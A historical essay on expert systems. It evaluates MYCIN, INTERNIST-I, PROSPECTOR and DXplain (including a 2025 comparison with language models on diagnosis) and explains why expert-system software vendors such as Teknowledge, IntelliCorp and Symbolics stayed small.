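MYCIN reached this standard even though its builders knew that its method of handling uncertainty was flawed. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, with negative values counting against the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.82, because the second rule closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.7 and certainty. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

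With this formula, weak evidence accumulates quickly. Ten rules with a strength of 0.2 produce a certainty of 0.89. That may be reasonable if the ten observations are unrelated, but not if they are all signs of one underlying fact, and the formula gives the same result in both cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the same book, edited by Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe in 1984, describes a worse fault in the first version. MYCIN added up the evidence for and against separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine good rules might bring the support for an organism to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything below 0.2, so one contrary rule could cancel all the evidence in favor. William van Melle replaced the subtraction with a formula that gives over 0.99 in the same case.

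MYCIN's certainty factors also mixed likelihood with danger. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight in burned patients to make sure the program considered it. A reader could not tell how much of the number reflected probability and how much reflected caution. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them.

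In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested whether any of this affected the treatment. They took the ten meningitis cases and rounded every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five equal steps, for instance, a factor could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of suspected organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
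| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The two-step scale is a drastic change because the experts used 0.2 and 0.8 most often, and rounding to the nearest half deletes every rule of strength 0.2 and turns every 0.8 into certainty. Even so, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, most conclusions came from a single rule, and one antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, so the program often prescribed the right drugs even when its list of suspected bacteria was wrong.

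The rounding experiment is good evidence that MYCIN's competence came from what its rules connected rather than the numbers attached to them. It doesn't show that the numbers were right, because rounding raises some factors and lowers others, so the experiment could not detect experts who had overstated all their evidence. The result also may not carry over to other fields. According to the chapter, there would have been reason to doubt it if MYCIN had needed to name one best diagnosis instead of a group of likely organisms.

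### What the medical programs left out

At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built INTERNIST-I, a program that had to name the patient's disease from the whole of internal medicine. It stored a profile of each disease as a list of findings. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that it explained, and lost points for expected findings that were absent and for important findings that it left unexplained. The program settled on a diagnosis when the leading disease was 90 points ahead of its nearest rival. A finding that occurs in only one disease added 80 points, so it could not decide a case alone.

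*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published in 1969. For each case, the journal printed the opinions of the hospital's doctors and an invited discussant, followed by the pathologists' findings, so INTERNIST-1's diagnoses could be checked against those findings. MYCIN had been compared only with expert opinion.

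The researchers started with 42 cases and discarded 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the patient's main diseases. The remaining 19 cases had 43 main diagnoses. Counting both firm diagnoses and correct first guesses, INTERNIST-I identified 25, the hospital's doctors 28 and the discussants 35. The program named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, and the doctors and discussants named 13 each. On cases its knowledge base covered, the program did nearly as well as the hospital's doctors and clearly worse than the discussants.

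The discarded cases are better evidence of how complete the knowledge base was. It had taken 15 person-years to build and held more than 500 diseases, which the researchers estimated at 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Difficult patients often have several diseases at once. At 75 per cent coverage, the chance that the knowledge base included all the diseases of a patient who had three was 0.75³, or 42 per cent. To cover nine such patients in ten, it would have needed about 97 per cent of the diagnoses. If the program found 58 per cent of the diagnoses in its knowledge base, and the knowledge base held three quarters of them, it would have found roughly 44 per cent of all the diagnoses in an unselected set of cases. It also could not conclude that a patient had a disease missing from its list.

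At the same pace, the missing quarter would have taken five or six more person-years, which a determined sponsor could have paid for. But adding diseases would not have fixed INTERNIST-I's most frequent error, attributing a finding to the wrong cause, which it made six times. One patient had low blood potassium and a brain disorder that liver failure can cause. Low potassium helps cause that disorder, but the disorder's profile listed causes and effects together, so the program treated the low potassium as explained and never looked for its source. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN, whose rules recorded associations without the reasons for them. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use.

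Commercial successors appeared during the 1980s, including QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-I, and DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) tested both, along with Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians wrote up from real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the experts produced their own.

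The correct diagnosis appeared in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses a program listed were relevant to the patient, and each program left out more than half of the possibilities on the experts' original list. But each also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered and agreed were relevant. These might be useful to a busy specialist, though a doctor had to discard most of the list to find them. The researchers recommended the programs for physicians able to separate the relevant diagnoses from the rest.

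### The molybdenum at Mount Tolman

Geologists can check a prediction by drilling, and the most celebrated success of any expert system came from PROSPECTOR, a program that recommended drilling sites. Built at the research institute SRI International in the 1970s, it compared a geologist's observations of a site with models of how particular ores form. Its method of handling uncertainty was closer to ordinary probability than MYCIN's, but required experts to give more than one number per rule.

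In about 1980, PROSPECTOR used the results of a mining company's exploration of Mount Tolman in Washington State to predict how far a molybdenum deposit extended. Drilling confirmed the prediction. The program is usually credited with finding molybdenum that geologists had missed, but how much it discovered is disputed because the company already knew that the mountain held the metal. Admirers valued the ore at as much as $100 million, but nobody has mined the deposit, so that figure is only an estimate.

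The prediction seems to have been genuine, since the program did not have the later drilling results, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge base was sound. If drilling next to known ore finds more of it half the time, a program with no geology in it would have had an even chance of being right. Without a count of the sites where PROSPECTOR was wrong, one success cannot show how much better it was than such a program. SRI's researchers ran a formal evaluation in 1979, but promoters preferred to cite the drilling success. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists the SRI evaluation, along with MYCIN's, as one of the very few that anyone had carried out on an expert system.

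### Knowledge that aged

Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's strong performance partly to its up-to-date rules. In one case, the best treatment was a combination of two antifungal drugs described only in recent issues of specialist journals. But *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980), another paper from the group, explains that the knowledge base needed continual updating as journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs.

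Paul Harmon told the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting that a knowledge base handed to another company would be out of date "within a year or two". He gave no data, and the rate must have varied, since XCON's rules changed far faster than those of American Express's Authorizer's Assistant. Even within MYCIN, the rules on the signs of infection would have lasted longer than those on drug choice, since bacteria become resistant and manufacturers introduce new drugs.

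A rule could also be right in one place and wrong in another. Bacteria respond to different drugs in different regions, and doctors' habits differ too, so critics objected when all the judges in MYCIN's first evaluation came from Stanford. Jan Aikins, a member of the group, warned colleagues in 1976 that specialists on the East Coast would probably not accept the certainty factors that Stanford's doctors had chosen.

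Updating a system was also risky, because a new rule could spoil answers that had been correct. To guard against this, the Stanford group kept a library of old cases and reran them all after each change. That protects the cases in the library, as long as someone also revises the expected answers when medicine changes.

Hansen Hsu, a historian at the museum, told the meeting what he had heard from Peter Hart during a break about Syntelligence, whose systems assessed loans and insurance. After the firm was sold, what it had learned stayed inside a private company. None of it went back to the universities, so no new generation of students learned it. Hsu understood that others were having to work much of it out again.

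This account prompted Harmon's remark about ageing, which makes the loss look smaller, since a copy of the underwriting rules would soon have been out of date wherever it was kept. But Syntelligence had also learned how to get judgement out of underwriters and into a program, and that kind of experience stays useful for longer. Stanford published MYCIN's rules, its evaluations and some of the group's electronic mail, so anyone can still study what went wrong. A firm selling its knowledge had good reason to keep it secret, so most of the good evidence about whether encoded knowledge was correct comes from medicine, and the underwriting and trading systems that made or lost money are nearly impossible to check.

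### DXplain, forty years on

Massachusetts General Hospital has maintained DXplain since the 1980s, and its knowledge base now covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with the spring 2024 versions of two language models, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The comparison used 36 difficult, unpublished cases, so the language models could not have read the answers during training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses for each patient.

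With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 cases, ChatGPT-4 in 23 and Gemini in 21. Without them, the figures were 20, 15 and 14. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers work in the laboratory that makes DXplain. On this evidence, a maintained expert system did about as well as the language models of early 2024.

All 36 diseases were in DXplain's knowledge base, so none of its misses came from a missing disease. The profile of one blood disorder lacked an important laboratory finding. For a patient with a torn aorta, the program counted the three-week duration of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. In several cases with vague symptoms and a rare disease, DXplain ranked common diseases higher. A person can find and correct some of these errors by reading one disease profile, which is harder to do with a language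 model. The two kinds of system also missed different patients. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis at least once in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one of the language models listed it in six of the other nine.

Later tests have used newer models. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, published in early 2026, covered 5,213 case reports of genetic disease. The best of seven language models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6 per cent of cases. Exomiser, a specialised program that matches a patient's signs against curated descriptions of diseases, did so in 35.5 per cent. The language models may have seen some of these published reports in training, which could have raised their scores. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a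 study at Mass General Brigham, the group that includes DXplain's hospital. The study tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases during 2025, and the models often did badly at listing possible diagnoses.

Feldman and colleagues warned that their result would probably change as language models improved, and the same applies to the other two tests. None of the three includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so they can't show which approach is ahead now. They do show that medical knowledge was still competitive more than thirty years after the vendors collapsed, in programs whose owners had kept carefully curating it.

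### Why doctors never used MYCIN on the wards

No hospital put MYCIN into routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as working in a research setting and needing further evaluation of its reliability and effectiveness before doctors relied on it. The 1979 study largely settled its reliability but left open whether practising physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible for its advice.

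*The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine stages between an idea and a product. MYCIN had passed the fourth, a formal test of its decisions. The fifth tested whether the intended users would accept the program where they worked, and almost no expert system had reached it. The remaining stages were field trials, studies of cost and benefit, changes to let the program run on other machines, and firm plans for keeping the knowledge current. Each of these would have been expensive and, for a university group, less interesting than the next research problem. The Stanford group went on to ONCOCIN, a program for managing cancer treatment, and designed its evaluations with MYCIN's in mind.

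MYCIN also faced practical obstacles. It ran on a shared research computer, and hospitals of the time had few electronic records it could read, so a doctor had to type answers to a long series of questions. In a university hospital, telephoning a specialist was quicker. The program would have been most useful in small hospitals without specialists, but those were the least likely to have a suitable computer or anyone to update the rules.

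Some doctors also objected to the idea of a computer giving medical advice. One judge in the second evaluation, who knew that the advice came from a program, doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The Stanford group blinded the next study because of such comments. Blinding worked for measuring accuracy, but doctors on a ward would always know that the advice came from a computer, so the blinded score could not predict how they would respond to it.

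A program meant to help doctors should also be judged by whether they do better with it than without it, not by its accuracy on test cases. Feldman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used the same 36 cases to test this, with medical students, residents and senior physicians consulting two diagnostic programs. Their diagnoses improved, and the students gained most. This is evidence against the worry that only an experienced physician could pick the useful suggestions out of a long list, though a student with time to study a written case has an easier task than a junior doctor working at night.

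Entering the data is still a burden. For the 2025 comparison, DXplain's developers had to translate each patient's findings into the program's fixed vocabulary, while the language models read each case as written. DXplain found the diagnosis in 26 cases when it received every finding and in 23 when it received only those doctors had thought relevant, so a hurried user who enters less will get worse advice. Feldman and colleagues report early work in which a language model reads the patient's notes and enters the findings into DXplain automatically. They would like such a system to alert doctors when the record supports a diagnosis nobody has considered, so that doctors would not have to suspect a mistake before consulting it.

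## Why expert-system vendors stayed small

Companies that sold expert-system tools found far fewer buyers than forecasters expected. According to Phillips, 1986 forecasts of the whole artificial-intelligence market for 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine Financial World, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Actual sales came to about $400 million, a fifth of the lowest forecast.

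Those figures cover more than expert systems, which alone brought in $74 million in 1985. A 1986 forecast put expert-system sales at $800 million in 1990, which would have required growth of about 61 per cent a year. Phillips warns that respected magazines printed very different numbers for the same year, so all of these figures are rough.

### What the tool vendors earned

Paul Harmon's estimate of American tool sales, made for Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter in January 1990, is the most detailed. He reconciled what vendors and customers told him, as he did for his count of working systems. Because he had promised his sources anonymity, he published totals by type of tool rather than by company. Many vendors who had helped in earlier years were reluctant this time, partly because 1989 had gone worse than they expected.

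| Income of US tool vendors, $ million | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| All products | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |
| Consulting, at 30 per cent of products | 20.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
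| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 | 141.1 |

The newsletter prints the last total as $131.1 million, but its rows add up to $141.1 million. The mid-sized row also differs from Harmon's text, which gives $23.5 million for 1988 and about $30 million for 1989. Someone may have entered those two figures one column too far to the right. If the text is correct, product income in 1989 was $87 million.

Harmon's figures may also be low. According to Phillips, IntelliCorp alone had revenue of $22 million in 1989, almost as much as Harmon estimated for all Lisp-based tools sold in the country. Training, consulting and foreign sales probably account for much of that. The research firm Ovum put the market at about twice Harmon's estimate, though Harmon thought Ovum had overlooked discounts. His figures also leave out hardware, finished applications and the large consulting firms. But even doubling his 1990 projection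 gives only about $280 million, roughly a third of the $800 million forecast.

Harmon was nevertheless optimistic. "The AI winter is over," he wrote, arguing that the weaker vendors had disappeared or were failing and the rest were about to have some prosperous years. He expected Aion, which sold a mainframe tool, to pass $30 million in sales by the end of 1990. His earlier forecasts gave some reason for doubt. He had projected sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools for 1989, but he later estimated that vendors had sold about 4,500 and 237.

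The prosperous years did not come. Gold Hill, which sold Lisp for personal computers, had once had 85 employees, but in March 1990 it laid off 11 of its remaining 21. IntelliCorp had no profitable year after 1989. Harmon had written that Lucid, the leading seller of Lisp for ordinary workstations, was clearly going to survive, but it ran out of cash and sold its products off in pieces. Aion merged with its main rival in 1992. Harmon did better in predicting that IntelliCorp would have to shrink and that Symbolics would struggle to become a software business.

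### Symbolics and the end of the Lisp machine

Lisp labels each piece of data with its type. The labels make programs easier to write and change, but an ordinary processor spends time handling them. Symbolics built processors that ran Lisp efficiently, but they were expensive.

Phillips explains why this advantage could not last. The number of transistors on an ordinary chip doubled about every eighteen months, and speed rose at roughly the same rate. If a Lisp machine ran a program four times as fast as an ordinary workstation and its maker did not improve it, the workstation would catch up in three years. If the maker doubled the machine's speed every three years, the lead would last six. Makers of ordinary workstations usually had more money to spend on improving their machines, and their customers did not have to connect an unfamiliar machine to the one that held the company's data.

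In 1983 Symbolics helped its competitors by laying off a group of programmers who were writing a version of Lisp for ordinary computers. They joined Tony Slocum of IntelliCorp and the Stanford Lisp specialist Richard Gabriel to start Lucid. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun all sold Lucid's Lisp with their own machines, so a customer could buy a Sun and run Lisp on it for much less than the price of a Symbolics machine.

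Symbolics' annual sales probably peaked at around $100 million in the mid-1980s, making it much larger than any of the software vendors. By January 1990, Harmon reported, the company was profitable but had turned its attention to software. He estimated that Lisp machines still made up 20 per cent of the hardware used for expert systems, but thought customers had bought most of them before 1989. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

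The collapse of the Lisp machine hurt companies whose tools ran on it, but it does not explain why the whole industry stayed small. Teknowledge sold a tool for personal computers from 1984, and at the end of 1985 it announced, before any other large vendor, that it would drop Lisp for C. Its expert-systems business still failed before its rivals' did. Harmon found that vendors of workstation tools written in C had trouble in 1989, as the Lisp vendors had in 1987 and 1988. Income from Lisp-based tools rose slightly in 1989, though Harmon had moved two more products into that category.

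### Three software companies

Phillips gives revenues and dates for the main software vendors, and the vendors' founders and employees recalled other figures and dates at the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting.

| | Teknowledge | IntelliCorp | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1981 | 1980, as IntelliGenetics | 1979 |
| Main tools | M.1 and S.1 | KEE | ART |
| Highest yearly sales | About $25 million, mid-1980s | About $22 million, 1989 | $20 million to $30 million |
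| End | Bankrupt in 2013 | Closed about 2002 | Sold to eGain in 2000 |

Teknowledge first earned money from teaching. Denny Brown, who joined in 1982, told the Computer History Museum that its courses ran from a one-day briefing for executives to a six-month programme. In 1984 the company released M.1, which cost $12,000, a fifth of the price of KEE. Its standard demonstration was the Wine Advisor, which used about 40 rules to choose a wine to go with a meal. Software Memories recounts that its author, who earned an investment-banking bonus for helping Teknowledge raise money, suggested a more serious demonstration, and the company replied that it lacked the resources. The author later regretted not taking this as a sign of how hard the tool was to use.

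Teknowledge also sold S.1, a more powerful tool for workstations. S.1 was incompatible with M.1, so customers who outgrew the cheaper product had to rewrite their rules. When the company went public in March 1986, investors paid 81 times its annual earnings. In the six months before that, half of its sales had come from services and only a quarter from software. In 1988 it lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. Around the end of that year it merged with American Cimflex, a maker of manufacturing systems that wanted a stock-market listing. The combined company went back to the name Teknowledge in 1993 and relied largely on DARPA contracts.

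IntelliCorp grew faster. According to its co-founder Peter Friedland, revenue rose from just over $2 million in 1984 to $9 million in 1985, after the company began selling KEE at the end of 1983. A second share offering in 1985 raised $22.7 million for about a quarter of the company, valuing it at around $90 million. In 1990 IntelliCorp bought another firm to get its tool KAPPA and began to play down KEE. Customers were confused and stopped buying. A deal to sell IntelliCorp for $34 million fell through in 1991, and it turned to planning software.

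Feigenbaum regretted that the company had not bought a business in another field. It had plenty of cash after the share offerings, he said, but its managers were expert-systems specialists and biologists who never thought of doing so. Symantec, which Gary Hendrix had started as an AI company, did expand this way, using the profits from Q&A, a program for personal computers, to buy other software firms, including the maker of Norton Utilities. It became far larger than any expert-systems vendor, but Hendrix left because "it wasn't AI anymore".

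After NASA copied ART, Inference used NASA's code to build a new product for personal computers and Unix workstations instead of suing. From 1988 to 1990, the consulting unit brought in most of the company's revenue and all of its profit. In 1990, Inference's researchers began work on software that stored past customer-support cases and found the ones most like a new call, so nobody had to write rules. This software became the company's main business.

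Carnegie Group, the fourth of the early software vendors, reached a little over $30 million, according to its co-founder Mark Fox. The four firms had different managers, investors and products, but all levelled off at between $20 million and $35 million a year. Peaks this similar suggest that something about the market or the product, rather than each company's own mistakes, held them all back.

### Customers without the skills

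Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that vendors stayed small because most customers struggled to build the skills to use their tools. Phillips agrees, writing that the best few programmers in America's top computer-science departments had designed the software for people like themselves. Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive, and a company needed them even to connect a Lisp-based expert system to its ordinary databases. IntelliCorp ran an apprenticeship programme for customers and could charge three times the usual rate for training, but its engineers built most of the successful systems that used KEE themselves or worked closely with the customers who built them.

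Vendors had to sell their own people's time. A software company can copy a finished product at almost no cost, but a consulting firm has to hire more staff to earn more money. Investors therefore wanted vendors to sell products, even though customers needed consultants.

A lower price did not solve the problem. Paperback Software's VP-Expert, a shell for personal computers with a list price of $249, had sold about 60,000 copies by January 1990, half of them in the previous year. Many went to schools. At the list price, 30,000 copies would have brought in $7.5 million, but Harmon estimated that all small tools together brought in $6.5 million in 1989, so the discounts must have been deep. He thought even these tools were too difficult for nonprogrammers.

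Doug Lenat, who advised Inference, told the Computer History Museum that the vendors should have eased their own bottleneck by building expert systems that helped people write and correct expert systems. TEIRESIAS, the companion program to MYCIN, had been a step in that direction.

### Computing departments and managers

Harmon thought the mainframe vendors had found a way to overcome the caution that Feigenbaum met in Shell's computing departments. Aion's tool ran on the IBM mainframes that those departments already owned. Companies that chose it as their standard bought one or a few mainframe copies and many cheaper ones for personal computers. Mainframe vendors' income doubled in 1989, from $11 million to $22 million.

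Aion is therefore a good test of two common explanations. Its founders had each spent 23 years at IBM, so they knew corporate computing and were not academics. Its rival AICorp had hired a former president of Cullinet, an established software company, and went public in June 1990 at a value of $80 million. Yet after Aion and AICorp merged, the new company soon turned to software for storing and analysing business data. Resistance from computing departments held vendors back, but even those that overcame it did not build a lasting business in expert systems.

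Poor management is harder to rule out. Feigenbaum said that IntelliCorp went through three or four chief executives in a few years, and that AI companies could attract only second- or third-rate managers because the field was little known. Carnegie Group dismissed a chief executive whose overspending was ruining the company. But Brad Allen of Inference pointed out that good managers go where the business looks lucrative, so weak management may have resulted from weak demand. Friedland argued that a chief executive as good as Oracle's Larry Ellison would have kept any of the companies alive. Haigh replied that the database business would have made somebody a billionaire even without Ellison.

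### Early sales that did not repeat

Allen says that federal money misled the first vendors. Phillips writes that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme gave aerospace companies $700 million to become expert in AI, and that this created an artificial demand for tools. Chuck Williams, a founder of Inference, said publicly in 1983 that selling tools would not work, but Inference launched a tool the next year. Friedland estimates that nearly 10,000 people came to a 1985 AI conference in Los Angeles, about 8,500 of them for the trade show.

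Software companies depend on keeping their customers. Burt Grad, an industry veteran who chaired the meeting, said that a vendor did well to break even on a first sale and made its money from maintenance fees. Peter Hart of Syntelligence put the usual fee at about 15 per cent of the price each year. At that rate, a vendor that sold $10 million of new software every year would collect $7.5 million a year in maintenance after five years if every customer kept paying. If four in five had finished their experiment and left, it would collect $1.5 million and would have to keep finding new buyers to keep its revenue level.

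Firms that relied on a few large clients had a similar weakness. Revenue at Applied Expert Systems, which built a financial-planning system for the insurer Travelers, fell from $8 million or $9 million to $2 million when changes in tax law led Travelers to drop it. In 1992 Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which provided 40 per cent of its revenue, and in 1996 it lost another client that provided 30 per cent.

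The lack of repeat sales explains better than any other cause why vendors grew fast and then stopped growing. But that lack itself needs explaining, because customers whose first system had earned a good return should have come back for more. Some did, such as Du Pont, which built hundreds of small systems but needed few expensive tools. Others probably never got a system into service because they could not find the knowledge or the people.

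### The comparison with relational databases

Friedland told the meeting that most young technology companies disappear, and that only one of the period's four leading biotechnology firms had survived. Grad answered that an industry may grow while its companies come and go, as the database industry had. He could not see why the expert-systems industry had not done the same.

Haigh points out that the expert-systems and relational database industries had similar origins. A relational database stores records in tables and lets a programmer request them without specifying how to find them. IBM's research division and Berkeley did the crucial work on relational databases, and start-ups close to universities sold the results. Their products became standard for corporate data.

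Brown thought database vendors grew larger partly because they had a shared language. Oracle and its competitors all used SQL, so a programmer who learned one product could use another. Each expert-system tool had its own way of writing rules. Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems replied that standards come after success, because nobody needs products to work together until many people are using them. Harmon agreed that standard tools would not have helped, since few companies needed the tools.

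McCune's stronger reply was that databases were replacing systems that every company already had. Firms kept records of orders, staff and payments before they bought relational databases, and they had budgets for record-keeping software. Few had a budget for capturing what their specialists knew. A firm could also load a new database from its old one, but someone had to interview a specialist to fill a new expert-system shell.

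Even excellent expert-system tools would have had a smaller market than databases, which makes the vendors' small size much weaker evidence that the technology failed. The technical complaint about acquiring knowledge still stands, however. Early database companies also had academic founders and difficult products, so neither can explain why expert-system vendors stayed small. One remaining difference is that the contents of an expert system had to be extracted from people's heads, which is part of the method itself.

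Better management and more modest promises might have saved some companies. The view that vendors oversold a working technology explains why sales rose so fast and then stopped, but it does not explain why no better-run competitor later took the market, as happened repeatedly in other kinds of software. Harmon recalled that when people asked Bill Gates whether Microsoft would enter the field, he always answered that there was not enough of a market.

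The view that expert systems became ordinary software fits the comparison best, as long as it doesn't include the claim that they could have supported an industry like Oracle's. An inference engine is a fairly small program, and a database or process-software company could add one to its existing products. IBM's purchase of ILOG shows that the technique had commercial value, but most customers wanted it as part of a larger product and bought it from the company that sold them the rest.
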